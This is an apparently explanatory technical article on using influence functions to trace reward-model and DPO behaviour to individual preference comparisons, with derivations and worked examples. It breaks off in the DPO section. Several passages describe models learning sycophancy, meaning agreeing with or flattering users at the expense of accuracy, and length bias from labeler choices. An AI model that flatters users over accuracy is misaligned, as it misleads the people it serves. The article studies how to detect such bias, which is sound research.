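# Influence functions for reward models and direct preference optimization: tracing model behaviour to individual preference comparisons

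## Preference comparisons, the two losses and influence functions

An influence function estimates how a trained model would change if one of its training examples counted for slightly more or slightly less. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s and 1980s to find the observations on which a fitted model most depended. Researchers have since applied it to neural networks, and more recently to a stage of language-model training in which each example is a comparison between two answers to the same prompt, with the better one marked. These comparisons shape much of a chat assistant's manner. When an assistant is long-winded or agrees with users who are wrong, its developers can use an influence function to score every comparison in the training set by its estimated contribution to the habit.

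### What a labeler's choice records

A preference comparison might use the prompt "At what temperature does water boil on the summit of Mount Everest?" One response says in a single sentence that it boils at about 70 °C, because the air pressure there is roughly a third of its value at sea level. The other covers the Celsius scale, pressure cookers and the difficulty of making tea on a climb in four paragraphs, and wrongly concludes that water boils at 100 °C everywhere. With forty more comparisons to judge, the labeler (the person, simulated person or model that decides which response wins) skims both and picks the longer one because it seems more thorough.

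A preference pair, or comparison, is written $z = (x, y_w, y_l)$, where $x$ is a prompt, $y_w$ the chosen response (the winner) and $y_l$ the rejected one (the loser). The pair doesn't record why the response was chosen. A model trained on it could come to favor thoroughness, length, four-paragraph answers or a false claim that the winner happens to contain, and a single pair doesn't determine which. Over thousands of pairs, the effects of features the winners share accumulate.

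### The Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model gives a response a single score. Developers usually build one from a language model by adding a layer on top that outputs one number, $r_\theta(x, y)$, where $\theta$ stands for all the weights that training can adjust. To connect scores with choices they assume the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, also take as their starting point:

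$$P(y_w \text{ beats } y_l \mid x) = \frac{e^{r_\theta(x,y_w)}}{e^{r_\theta(x,y_w)} + e^{r_\theta(x,y_l)}} = \sigma(m), \qquad m = r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

Here $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability, and $m$ is the margin, the score of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one. The Bradley–Terry loss is minus the log of the probability that the model assigns to the labeler's actual choice:

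$$\ell_{\text{BT}}(z;\theta) = -\log \sigma(m)$$

With a margin of 2, the model gives the labeler's choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. With a margin of 0, the loss is 0.69. If the model scores the short Everest answer 2 points above the long one, although the labeler preferred the long one, the loss is 2.13. Training will then move the two scores toward the labeler's mistaken ranking.

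The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to the Everest prompt does not change the loss, so comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) conclude more broadly that many different reward functions fit the same comparisons, that more data does not fix this, and that a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from one that matters.

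In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers then use the reward model to train the language model, called the policy. The policy writes response $y$ to prompt $x$ with probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$.

### The DPO loss and the reference policy

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy on the preference pairs with no separate reward model. The derivation begins with the objective of RLHF, which is to find the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

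$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen model that is usually the checkpoint from which training starts; $D_{\text{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

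$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy is the reference with every response's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one, and it is a sum over every possible response, far too long to compute. But the equation also runs backwards. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

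and since $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, it drops out as soon as one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Rafailov and colleagues put what is left into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the policy in training in place of the ideal one:

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}}(z;\theta) = -\log \sigma(m_{\text{DPO}}), \qquad m_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,\big[g(y_w) - g(y_l)\big], \qquad g(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

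Here $g(y)$ is how much log-probability a response has gained over the reference, and $m_{\text{DPO}}$ is the implicit margin. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert reduces the margin to four numbers per pair: the log-probability of each response under the policy and under the reference. Suppose the long Everest answer has a log-probability of −200 under the reference and −190 under the policy, and the short one has −30 and −35. The long answer has gained 10 and the short one has lost 5, so with $\beta = 0.1$ the margin is 1.5 and the loss is 0.20.

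Those numbers also show why the loss includes a reference model. A long text has a tiny probability under any language model because its probability is a product over many words, so raw probabilities would strongly favour the single sentence over the four paragraphs. Dividing by the reference model's probability leaves the change since training began. If the policy starts as a copy of the reference, as it usually does, every pair starts with a margin of zero and a loss of 0.69.

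Besides its role in the loss, the reference keeps the policy from drifting too far. Rafailov and colleagues want this because a reward model is accurate only near the text it was trained on, and because an unconstrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring responses. According to Lambert, a large $\beta$ keeps the policy close to the reference, while a small one lets it over-optimize. He also warns that the loss depends only on the margin, so the model can lower the loss while the chosen response becomes *less* probable, provided the rejected one falls faster. A low DPO loss on a pair therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will write anything like the chosen response. The reference also affects influence scores through the margin, which needs a separate derivation.

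### Length bias and sycophancy in preference data

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, applied influence functions to reward models to look for two labeler biases. Length bias is a preference for longer responses beyond what their quality explains. Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or usefulness, and a labeler with a sycophancy bias rewards it. Both terms also apply to models that have learned these habits.

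The evidence for length bias is fairly solid. Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Loose lips sink ships*, trained a reward model on Anthropic's HH dataset, a public collection of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, and found that its scores for 4,000 responses rose strongly with length. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (Zhao, Cai and colleagues, 2025) used test pairs from the same dataset, in which the longer response had won only 58% of the time. The trained reward models scored the longer response higher more often than that. One built on the language model Qwen2.5-7B agreed with the label on 80.7% of pairs where the longer response had won and on 56.9% of those where the shorter one had. For a reward model built on Gemma2-9B, the figures were 80.9% and 47.6%, the latter slightly worse than chance.

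The length difference varies across other datasets. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that in clinical comparisons the winning responses are systematically longer without being better on the criteria that matter for safety. In the data behind *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026), chosen responses average 956 characters, barely more than the 940 for rejected ones. A longer winner is not in itself a sign of bias. Zhao and colleagues concede that people often have good reason to like detail, and that some prompts call for it. The Everest pair is biased, though, because the longer answer was wrong.

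The evidence on sycophancy is thinner and mixed. *ELEPHANT* (2025), a study of sycophancy in social situations, covers 1,404 requests for personal advice from three public datasets. Preferred responses scored significantly higher on emotional validation and indirect language, but no differently on the study's measures of indirect action and framing. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) reports that preferred responses in three other datasets were also somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common and the largest gaps often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

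*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) describes a preference set in which a judge model found agreement with the user in 5.93% of chosen responses and 6.41% of rejected ones. When exactly one response in a pair endorsed a user's false premise, it was the chosen one only 10.6% of the time. If anything, the labels ran against sycophancy, yet sycophantic agreement still transferred through training on them. The paper suggests that the signal may be spread very faintly across many pairs. If so, sycophancy would be hard to trace to particular pairs, because methods that rank individual pairs work best when a few pairs account for most of the trait.

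The two traits are also correlated. Lamparth and colleagues had a judge model label 14,375 answers by eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had found the poster at fault. The answers that endorsed the poster were about 125 characters shorter. These are model outputs, not preference data, but if the same holds in preference pairs, a search for length-biased comparisons could also find sycophantic ones, or hide them.

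### The influence formula

The direct way to test whether the Everest pair made any difference is to delete it, retrain the model and compare. Koh and Liang (2017), who brought influence functions into modern machine learning with *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, pose this leave-one-out question and rule out retraining as too slow. Min and colleagues trained each of their reward models on 15,000 pairs, so testing every pair would take 15,000 more training runs per model. At an hour a run, that is about 20 months of computing.

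The way around this is to change a pair's weight by a tiny amount instead of deleting the pair, and to work out the consequence with calculus. Let $\hat\theta$ be the weights that minimize the average training loss over $n$ pairs, and let $\hat\theta_\varepsilon$ be the weights that minimize the same average plus an extra $\varepsilon\, \ell(z;\theta)$ for one pair $z$. At a minimum the slope of the loss is zero. The extra term tilts the loss slightly, by $\varepsilon \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$, where $\nabla$ denotes the gradient, the list of slopes with respect to every weight. The minimum then slides until the curvature of the original loss cancels the tilt:

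$$H\,(\hat\theta_\varepsilon - \hat\theta) + \varepsilon \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta) \approx 0$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The shift in the weights per unit of $\varepsilon$ is $-H^{-1}\nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$.

Nobody much cares about individual weights, so the last step translates the shift into behavior. That takes a validation set, a group of pairs chosen to represent the behavior under study, with total loss $L_{\text{val}}$. By the chain rule,

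$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta)^{\top}\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$$

This is the influence score. It applies to any differentiable loss, and Min and colleagues apply it to reward models by using the Bradley–Terry loss. Deleting a pair $z$ amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so the predicted change in validation loss is $-\mathcal{I}(z)/n$.

The training gradient $\nabla \ell(z;\hat\theta)$ gives the direction in which the pair would move the weights, and how strongly. A pair that the model already fits well has a gradient near zero and so has little influence. The validation gradient gives the directions in which the validation loss increases. The inverse Hessian rescales each direction by how freely the weights can move along it. The curvature is high, and its inverse small, in directions where the rest of the training data tightly constrain the weights.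 If the other data don't constrain a direction, one pair can move the weights a long way along it. The minus sign appears because training moves the weights against the gradient.

A model with two weights shows how the Hessian changes an influence score. Let the training gradient be $(1, 1)$ and the validation gradient $(1, -1)$. Their dot product is zero, so without the Hessian the pair appears irrelevant. If the curvature is 10 along the first weight and 0.1 along the second, the score is $-(1/10 - 1/0.1) = 9.9$, which means the pair is harmful. Nearly all of that score comes from the second weight, where the curvature is low. Koh and Liang saw something similar with a simple classifier of handwritten digits. When they left out the Hessian, every training image with the same label as the test image appeared helpful, though many were harmful.

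### Three assumptions, and damping and LoRA

The derivation requires $\hat\theta$ to be a true minimum of the training loss, since otherwise a nonzero gradient remains that has nothing to do with the pair. The Hessian must be invertible, which Koh and Liang ensure by assuming a strictly convex loss. The change in weight must also be small, because the derivation uses a quadratic approximation of the loss around one point. This condition is easily met for one pair in 15,000, but may not be for all the pairs from one labeler or every pair whose preferred response is long. Koh and Liang leave the effect of whole groups as an open question.

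Language models routinely fail the first two conditions. Developers stop training after a set number of passes, four in the case of Min and colleagues, and the loss has flat and downward-curving directions. The usual repair is damping, which adds a small constant $\lambda$ to the curvature in every direction so that the matrix has an inverse and no direction has near-zero curvature. The choice of $\lambda$ can change the score substantially. In the two-weight example, $\lambda = 1$ lowers it from 9.9 to 0.8. Koh and Liang tried the damped formula on an image network with only 2,616 weights that had not finished training, and its predictions for the 100 most influential images still correlated at 0.86 with the results of retraining.

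Preference tuning involves more parameters. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) reduces the number by freezing the original model and training only a small set of added weights, so an influence score computed on those weights covers only what they learned. In the reward models of Min and colleagues, built on the eight-billion-weight Llama-3-8B, the gradient of one pair still has 42 million entries. The corresponding Hessian would have about 1.8 million billion entries, which would take seven petabytes to store at 32-bit precision, and it would still have to be inverted. Practical methods such as EK-FAC, DataInf and conjugate gradients avoid forming the full matrix, and gradient similarity does not use it at all.

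### Positive means harmful

In the convention used throughout, a positive influence score means that giving the pair more weight *raises* the validation loss. Whether that is bad depends on the validation set. If a correct, concise answer won in each validation pair, the Everest pair should score positive, because it moves the model away from preferring such answers. Against a validation set full of long winners, the same pair would probably score negative. Min and colleagues stress this dependence and design their validation sets to match the bias they want to detect.

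Papers disagree on the sign of the influence score. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) uses the opposite sign to the definition above, so a positive value marks an example whose removal would lower the model's confidence in its prediction. It then rescales the scores across the training set. Koh and Liang define the score as above but flip the sign in several of their plots, where the most helpful images are the most positive. Min and colleagues also define it as above and call pairs with positive scores "negatively-contributing", which is accurate but very easy to misread. Anyone comparing scores between papers has to check each paper's definition.

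Two questions remain for preference data. The first is whether anyone can compute influence scores for comparisons on models with billions of weights without approximations that ruin the scores. The second is whether the highest-scoring pairs are really responsible for a trait. Some pairs will rank highest even if none had any effect, so the second question needs a check that doesn't depend on the formula. Experimenters can plant biased labels and check whether those pairs score highest, have people reread the flagged comparisons, or retrain the model without them.

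## What the Bradley–Terry loss does to an influence score

The influence formula uses the gradient of the loss for each pair and the Hessian over the whole training set. Both are easy to write down for the Bradley–Terry loss, because the model's weights affect it only through the margin. Two numbers computed from a pair's margin scale its gradient and its contribution to the Hessian.

### The gradient of one pair

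The slope of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to the margin is

$$\frac{d\ell_{\text{BT}}}{dm} = -\frac{\sigma(m)\,(1-\sigma(m))}{\sigma(m)} = -(1-\sigma(m)) = -e$$

The number $e$ is the error weight, the probability that the model gives to the response the labeler rejected. The chain rule turns this into a gradient with respect to the model's weights:

$$\nabla \ell_{\text{BT}}(z;\theta) = -e\,\nabla m, \qquad \nabla m = \nabla r_\theta(x,y_w) - \nabla r_\theta(x,y_l)$$

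The margin gradient $\nabla m$ shows how much the margin would grow if each model parameter increased slightly. Training moves the parameters along $\nabla m$, and the error weight scales the size of the step. For the mislabeled Everest pair, which has a margin of −2, the error weight is 0.88, close to the maximum of 1. With a margin of 2, it would be 0.12.

Since $\nabla m$ is the difference between the two responses' score gradients, anything that contributes equally to both cancels out. If both responses flatter the user equally, and their scores have the same gradient on the weights that reward flattery, the pair's gradient on those weights is zero, however strong the flattery is. An influence score can therefore connect a pair with sycophancy only if one response is more sycophantic than the other. Likewise, a comparison between two 900-word answers gives almost no information about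 whether the labeler prefers long answers.

The validation loss is a sum of Bradley–Terry losses, so its gradient has the same form. Putting both gradients into the influence formula gives

$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,e \sum_{v} e_v\, \nabla m_v^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla m$$

where $v$ runs over the validation pairs. The score is negative when extra weight on the training pair widens the validation margins, and positive when it narrows them.

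If the model assigns 10% probability to a training pair's label, that pair has an error weight of 0.9. At 99%, the weight is 0.01, so the first pair's influence score is ninety times as large, all else equal. Validation pairs have error weights too, so one that the model already gets right with 99% confidence adds almost nothing to the sum. Validation pairs in which the concise response is preferred will therefore expose length-biased training pairs only if the model is still wrong or hesitant about some of those validation pairs.

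### The Hessian, and in what sense the loss is convex

Differentiating a second time gives two terms:

$$\nabla^2 \ell_{\text{BT}}(z;\theta) = c\,\nabla m\,\nabla m^{\top} - e\,\nabla^2 m, \qquad c = \sigma(m)\,(1-\sigma(m))$$

The first term comes from the curvature of the loss as a function of the margin. Its size depends on the curvature weight $c$, which peaks at 0.25 when the margin is zero and falls toward zero as the margin grows in either direction. The second term comes from the curvature of the margin as a function of the model's weights.

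A function is convex if its curvature is never negative in any direction. The Bradley–Terry loss is a convex function of the margin because $c$ is always positive. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes reward-model training as "logistic regression on reward differences". Logistic regression is also convex in the weights, because its features are fixed and its margin is linear in the weights, so $\nabla^2 m$ is zero. A neural network learns its features, so the second term can make the curvature negative.

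A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, is enough to show that the loss isn't always convex in the weights. Suppose the reward is $a \times b$ times some feature, and the chosen response has one more unit of the feature than the rejected one, so that $m = ab$. The loss is 0.31 at both $a=b=1$ and $a=b=-1$, but 0.69 at the halfway point, $a=b=0$. A convex function never rises above the straight line joining two of its points, so this loss isn't convex. At the halfway point the margin gradient is zero, which leaves only the second term of the Hessian, and the Hessian's eigenvalues (the curvatures along its two main directions) are +0.5 and −0.5. LoRA creates the same structure even in an otherwise linear model, because its added weights are the product of two small matrices.

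Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, used influence scores to relate individual preference pairs to changes in a model's trustworthiness. They call the losses for supervised fine-tuning, reward modeling and DPO "all convex" and cite this as theoretical support for using DataInf. The two preference losses are convex in the margin (DPO has the same loss with a different margin). But the influence derivation needs convexity in the weights, which these losses lack for the language models of up to 7 billion weights that Li and colleagues studied. Before scoring the pairs, they also convert their fully fine-tuned models to LoRA form by matrix factorization, which introduces products of weights like $ab$.

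Convexity in the margin is still useful. It guarantees that the first term of the Hessian is never negative, and the usual practice is to keep that term and drop the other:

$$G = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i c_i\, \nabla m_i \nabla m_i^{\top}$$

This is the Gauss–Newton matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives a short proof that it is positive semidefinite in the general case. For any direction $v$, the curvature $v^\top G v$ is an average of terms $c_i(\nabla m_i^\top v)^2$, none of which can be negative. Damping then makes the matrix invertible. A weaker version of the claim by Li and colleagues would therefore be correct, but DataInf doesn't need even that. Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, show that DataInf builds its curvature matrix from outer products of loss gradients, which makes it positive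 semidefinite for any loss, convex or not.

The Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the weights for Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes between two answers. The weights are the models' scores, one per model, and the margin is the difference between two scores, so $\nabla^2 m = 0$. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences*, used a first-order approximation to estimate which votes mattered most, then dropped those votes and refitted the scores exactly. Removing 0.003% of the votes changed the top-ranked model. Refitting a leaderboard takes little compute, so they could check every ranking change they report. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, compared influence estimates with leave-one-out retraining and found good agreement for logistic regression and poor agreement for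 neural networks.

### What the Gauss–Newton matrix leaves out

Bae and colleagues also explain what the damped Gauss–Newton version estimates when the weights are not at a minimum. They replace each training loss with the amount by which it rises above its own tangent line at the model's present output. For a preference pair with present margin $\hat m$, that is

$$D(m,\hat m) = \ell(m) - \ell(\hat m) - \ell'(\hat m)\,(m-\hat m)$$

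which is called a Bregman divergence. It is zero at the present margin and so is its slope. The slope is what multiplied $\nabla^2 m$ in the Hessian, so that term vanishes, and the curvature at the present weights is exactly $c\,\nabla m \nabla m^\top$. A penalty on moving the weights supplies the damping. The resulting score answers a modified question: how would the validation loss respond if this pair counted for more while the model stayed close to its present margins and its present weights? *Steering by Influence* (2026) stresses that for this question the Gauss–Newton matrix is not an approximation. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopts the same reading. It is a sensible question to ask of a reward model after four epochs of training, but it is not the question of what would happen if someone deleted the pair and trained again from the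 start.

*Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) proves a bound on the gap between the true Hessian and its approximation that shrinks as the model fits its data better. For a preference pair, the dropped term has weight $e$ and the kept term has weight $c$, with $e/c = 1/\sigma(m)$. When the model gives the label a probability of 99%, the two weights are about equal and both are tiny. At 10%, the dropped term has ten times the weight of the kept one. The effect of dropping it also depends on the margin's curvature, which varies from model to model. Still, the omission matters most for pairs whose labels have low probability under the model, which are the pairs a search for bad labels is meant to find.

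*Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning* (Fein and Aranguiz-Dias, 2025) uses the true Hessian for a reward model built on the one-billion-weight version of Llama 3.2, where LoRA leaves about 1.2 million weights to consider. The method multiplies the Hessian by a vector using two passes of backpropagation, without forming the matrix. It adds damping of 0.01 "to guarantee positive definiteness", but this works only if every eigenvalue is above −0.01, a condition that Wei and colleagues state explicitly for their own derivation. In the $ab$ example, the lowest eigenvalue is −0.5, and damping of 0.01 would raise it only to −0.49. Fein and Aranguiz-Dias report no eigenvalues, so they are assuming that the damped Hessian of their reward model is positive definite.

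*Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates how the expected loss on each part of a benchmark would change if a given training pair counted for more. It does this by sampling many sets of weights near those of a trained Bradley–Terry reward model, without using a matrix of second derivatives.

### Gauss–Newton weights against empirical Fisher weights

There is a second way to build a curvature matrix from first derivatives, and it is easy to confuse with the first. Statisticians use the Fisher information matrix, the average outer product of gradients when the labels are drawn from the model's own probabilities. For a single pair the model would produce the actual label with probability $\sigma$, giving a squared error weight of $(1-\sigma)^2$, and the opposite label with probability $1-\sigma$, giving $\sigma^2$. The average is

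$$\sigma(1-\sigma)^2 + (1-\sigma)\sigma^2 = \sigma(1-\sigma) = c$$

so the Fisher matrix and the Gauss–Newton matrix are the same thing here. The empirical Fisher uses only the label that the labeler gave. It weights each pair's outer product by $e^2$.

| Probability the model gives the label | Error weight $e$ | Gauss–Newton weight $c$ | Empirical Fisher weight $e^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.81 |
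| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 90% | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |

The Gauss–Newton weight is the same at 10% and 90% because, unlike the empirical Fisher weight, it doesn't depend on which response won. The ratio of the empirical Fisher weight to the Gauss–Newton weight, $e^2/c$, is $\exp(-m)$, which is the odds that the model gives against the label. It is 9 for the pair at 10% and 1/99 for the pair at 99%.

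The two matrices can still agree on average. Suppose ten pairs are alike except for their labels, and the model gives the same response a 90% probability of being preferred in each. If labelers chose that response nine times and the other once, the empirical Fisher weights add up to $9 \times 0.01 + 0.81 = 0.90$, as do the ten Gauss–Newton weights of 0.09. If labelers chose the other response twice, the empirical Fisher total rises to 1.70, and if they never chose it, the total falls to 0.10. The Gauss–Newton total is 0.90 in every case.

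The Fisher and the empirical Fisher therefore agree when labels go against the model about as often as its own probabilities imply. Kunstner and colleagues give two conditions for this: the model must be able to reproduce the true distribution of labels, and there must be enough data, relative to the model's capacity, to find it. They doubt that machine-learning models usually meet either. A large network can fit nearly all of its training labels, and the empirical Fisher then shrinks toward zero. The match can also be poor when accuracy is high. In their logistic-regression illustrations, it is poor in the cases where the model's assumptions are wrong, although the classifier is right at least 85% of the time. It is good in the case where the assumptions hold, with an accuracy of 73%. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) had already described the empirical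 Fisher as considerably less useful as a curvature matrix.

Mislabeled pairs make the two differ because the averaging fails for them. Noise spread evenly over the data does little harm, since a model can learn to assign 90% probability where labelers agree 90% of the time. Biased labels, however, tend to cluster. Suppose a direction in the weights corresponds to "long, wrong answers win" and only a few mislabeled pairs affect it. The model gives all of their labels low probability, and no pairs with well-predicted labels bring the average down along that direction.

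In the extreme case, only one pair constrains a given direction, and the influence formula divides that pair's gradient by curvature that comes from the pair alone. Let $c$ be the probability the model gives to the recorded preference, and let $e = 1 - c$. With Gauss–Newton weights, the resulting shift is proportional to $e/(ce) = 1/c$, which is 10 for a pair the model gives 10% and 1.01 for a pair it gives 99%. With empirical Fisher weights, the shift is proportional to $e/e^2 = 1/e$, which reverses the order, giving 1.1 for the first pair and 100 for the second. The disputed pair's large gradient inflates its own curvature estimate, and inverting that estimate shrinks its influence. Damping softens both effects, and real pairs share their directions with thousands of others, so reversals this extreme should not be expected in practice. But the tendency is relevant to bias detection, because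 the matrix that Min and colleagues use is built from gradients of the preference loss and thus has empirical Fisher weights.

### Removing a pair and swapping its label

Someone who finds a suspicious pair can delete it or reverse its label. The Bradley–Terry loss gives a simple relation between the two. Reversing the label changes the margin from $m$ to $-m$, the margin gradient from $\nabla m$ to $-\nabla m$ and the error weight from $e$ to $1-e$. The pair's gradient was $-e\nabla m$ and becomes $(1-e)\nabla m$, so

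$$\text{removal changes the total gradient by } e\,\nabla m, \qquad \text{a swap changes it by } (1-e)\nabla m + e\nabla m = \nabla m$$

Removing a pair and swapping its label push the model's parameters in the same direction. Removal has a strength equal to the error weight $e$, which is one minus the probability the model gives the recorded preference, while a swap always has a strength of 1. When that probability is 99%, a swap is 100 times as strong as removal. When it is 10%, a swap is only about 1.1 times as strong, so deleting a label to which the model gives a low probability does almost as much as correcting it. These are estimates for a small change at the current parameters, and the error weights change as the parameters move.

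Oyarhoseini, Lin and Karimi (2026), in *A Unified Perturbation Framework for Analyzing Leaderboard Stability and Manipulation*, apply the same relation to leaderboards. They estimate the effect of a flip as the influence of the reversed match minus that of the original, then refit the scores to count the changes needed to unseat the top model. This took 5 removals or 3 flips on a set of 57,477 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, 50 removals or 25 flips on a leaderboard of models that interpret images, and 92 or 46 on the expert-judged MT-Bench. The formula predicts a ratio of two for evenly matched opponents, whose error weights are near 0.5. On WebDev Arena, it took 179 removals but only 12 flips. That would fit a leader that wins most of its matches comfortably, since each win would have a small error weight and removing it would change the scores little, but the paper doesn't give the error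 weights needed to check this.

A swap also leaves the Gauss–Newton matrix unchanged at the current weights, because $c$ is the same for $m$ and $-m$ and the two minus signs in the outer product cancel. The empirical Fisher weight changes from $e^2$ to $(1-e)^2$. If an auditor flips a batch of labels and recomputes the scores without retraining, only the empirical Fisher matrix will change.

### Four pairs and two features

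A reward model with two features is small enough to work through by hand. Let the reward be $1 \times \text{quality} + 0.5 \times \text{length}$, so the model likes good answers and also has some taste for long ones. For each training pair, only the chosen response's features minus the rejected one's matter:

- A is (1, 0): the winner is better and equally long.
- B is (1, 1): the winner is better and longer.
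- C is (−1, 2): the winner is worse and much longer, as in the Everest pair.
- D is (1, −1): the winner is better and shorter.

The single validation pair is (0, −1), where the two answers are equally good and the shorter one won. Its margin is −0.5, so the model gives the correct label only 38%, and its error weight is 0.62. Because the margin is linear in the two weights, the margin gradient of each pair is just its feature difference and $\nabla^2 m$ is zero. Here the Gauss–Newton matrix is the exact Hessian. Summed over the four pairs, it and its inverse are

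$$G = \begin{pmatrix} 0.83 & -0.59 \\ -0.59 & 1.38 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad G^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.72 & 0.73 \\ 0.73 & 1.03 \end{pmatrix}$$

Using the sum instead of the average divides each score by four, the number of pairs. The predicted change in validation loss from removing a pair is then the negative of its score.

| Pair | Margin | Error weight | Curvature weight | Score with Gauss–Newton | Score without curvature | Score with empirical Fisher |
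|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.48 |
| B (1, 1) | 1.5 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.59 |
| C (−1, 2) | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.56 |
| D (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.24 | −0.07 | −0.24 | 0.12 |

Without curvature, the score for C is $-0.5 \times 0.62 \times (-2) = 0.62$. The last factor is the dot product of C's difference with the validation pair's, which depends only on length. C ranks first because it has the largest length difference and the largest error weight. With the Gauss–Newton matrix, C still ranks first, but by a smaller margin, because it contributes most of the curvature in the length direction.

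Pair A's two answers are equally long, so its dot product with the validation pair is zero and gradient similarity gives it no influence on length. Its Gauss–Newton score is 0.12, which comes from the off-diagonal entries of the matrix. Giving A more weight raises the quality weight, which lowers the margin on C, whose winner was worse, and widens the margin on D. The length weight then has to rise to restore the balance. Per unit of extra weight on A, the quality weight goes up by 0.46 and the length weight by 0.20, and the increase in the length weight raises the loss on the validation pair. So A does add to this small model's preference for length, but only because C is in the data. A's own label is correct. A positive score is an estimate that depends on the whole training set, so it doesn't establish that the pair is mislabelled.

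With empirical Fisher weights, B overtakes C, and D changes sign. The model is already fairly confident about A and B, so their squared error weights are small and the matrix treats the quality direction as much looser than it is. A search for the worst length-biased label would put B first, a pair whose winner was better. (This is without damping. As damping grows, all of these rankings approach the one without curvature.)

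Ranking by the effect of a swap gives yet another order. Dividing each Gauss–Newton score by the error weight gives a predicted fall in validation loss of 0.83 for swapping C and 1.09 for swapping B. The validation loss starts at only 0.97 and can't go below zero, so the estimate for B is impossible, because a first-order estimate is being applied to a large change. Even if the estimate were accurate, swapping B would teach the model that a worse answer beats a better one. The validation loss can't reveal this harm because the two answers in the validation set are equally good.

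The weights (1, 0.5) also do not minimize the training loss. The total gradient there is (−0.33, −0.80), so further training would raise both weights, the length weight faster. The loss has no minimum, because weights of (1.5, 1) rank all four pairs correctly and scaling them up brings the loss ever closer to zero. Although the loss is convex, it therefore violates the assumption that a best set of weights exists. Adding a penalty on large weights would ensure that one does.

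Wei and colleagues derive a correction for weights that have not reached a minimum. They estimate the step $\Delta\theta$ that further training on all the data would take, and their formula in effect replaces a pair's error weight $e$ with $e - c\,\nabla m^\top \Delta\theta$, its predicted value after that step. In the example, the undamped step is (1.15, 1.07), and the corrected Gauss–Newton scores are 0.02 for A, −0.16 for B, 0.21 for C and −0.07 for D. C remains the most harmful pair, at half its earlier score. B turns from harmful to helpful, but only because its predicted error weight is −0.15, and a real error weight can't be negative. The step is too long for a linear prediction to be accurate, and damping would shorten it.

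Continuing training on A, B and D alone would directly check the score for C. The length weight would go to zero, where the gradients from B and D cancel. The validation loss would fall by 0.28, from 0.97 to 0.69, whereas the Gauss–Newton score predicted a fall of 0.42. If training continued with C included, the length weight and the validation loss would both grow without limit.

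## How the reference policy changes influence under DPO

DPO uses the Bradley–Terry loss with a different margin, so the influence formula keeps its form but the quantities in it change. A frozen reference policy affects how far a preference pair moves the weights, but not in which direction.

### The formula for a DPO pair

Let the policy gap be the log-probability of the chosen response minus that of the rejected one, and let the reference gap be the same difference under the reference policy:

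$$\Delta_\theta = \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x), \qquad m_{\text{DPO}} = \beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}})$$

Nothing in $\Delta_{\text{ref}}$ depends on the weights in training, so it disappears when the margin is differentiated:

$$\nabla m_{\text{DPO}} = \beta u, \qquad u = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

The influence score of a DPO pair is therefore

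$$\mathcal{I}(z) = -\,\beta^2\, e \sum_v e_v\, u_v^{\top} H^{-1} u$$

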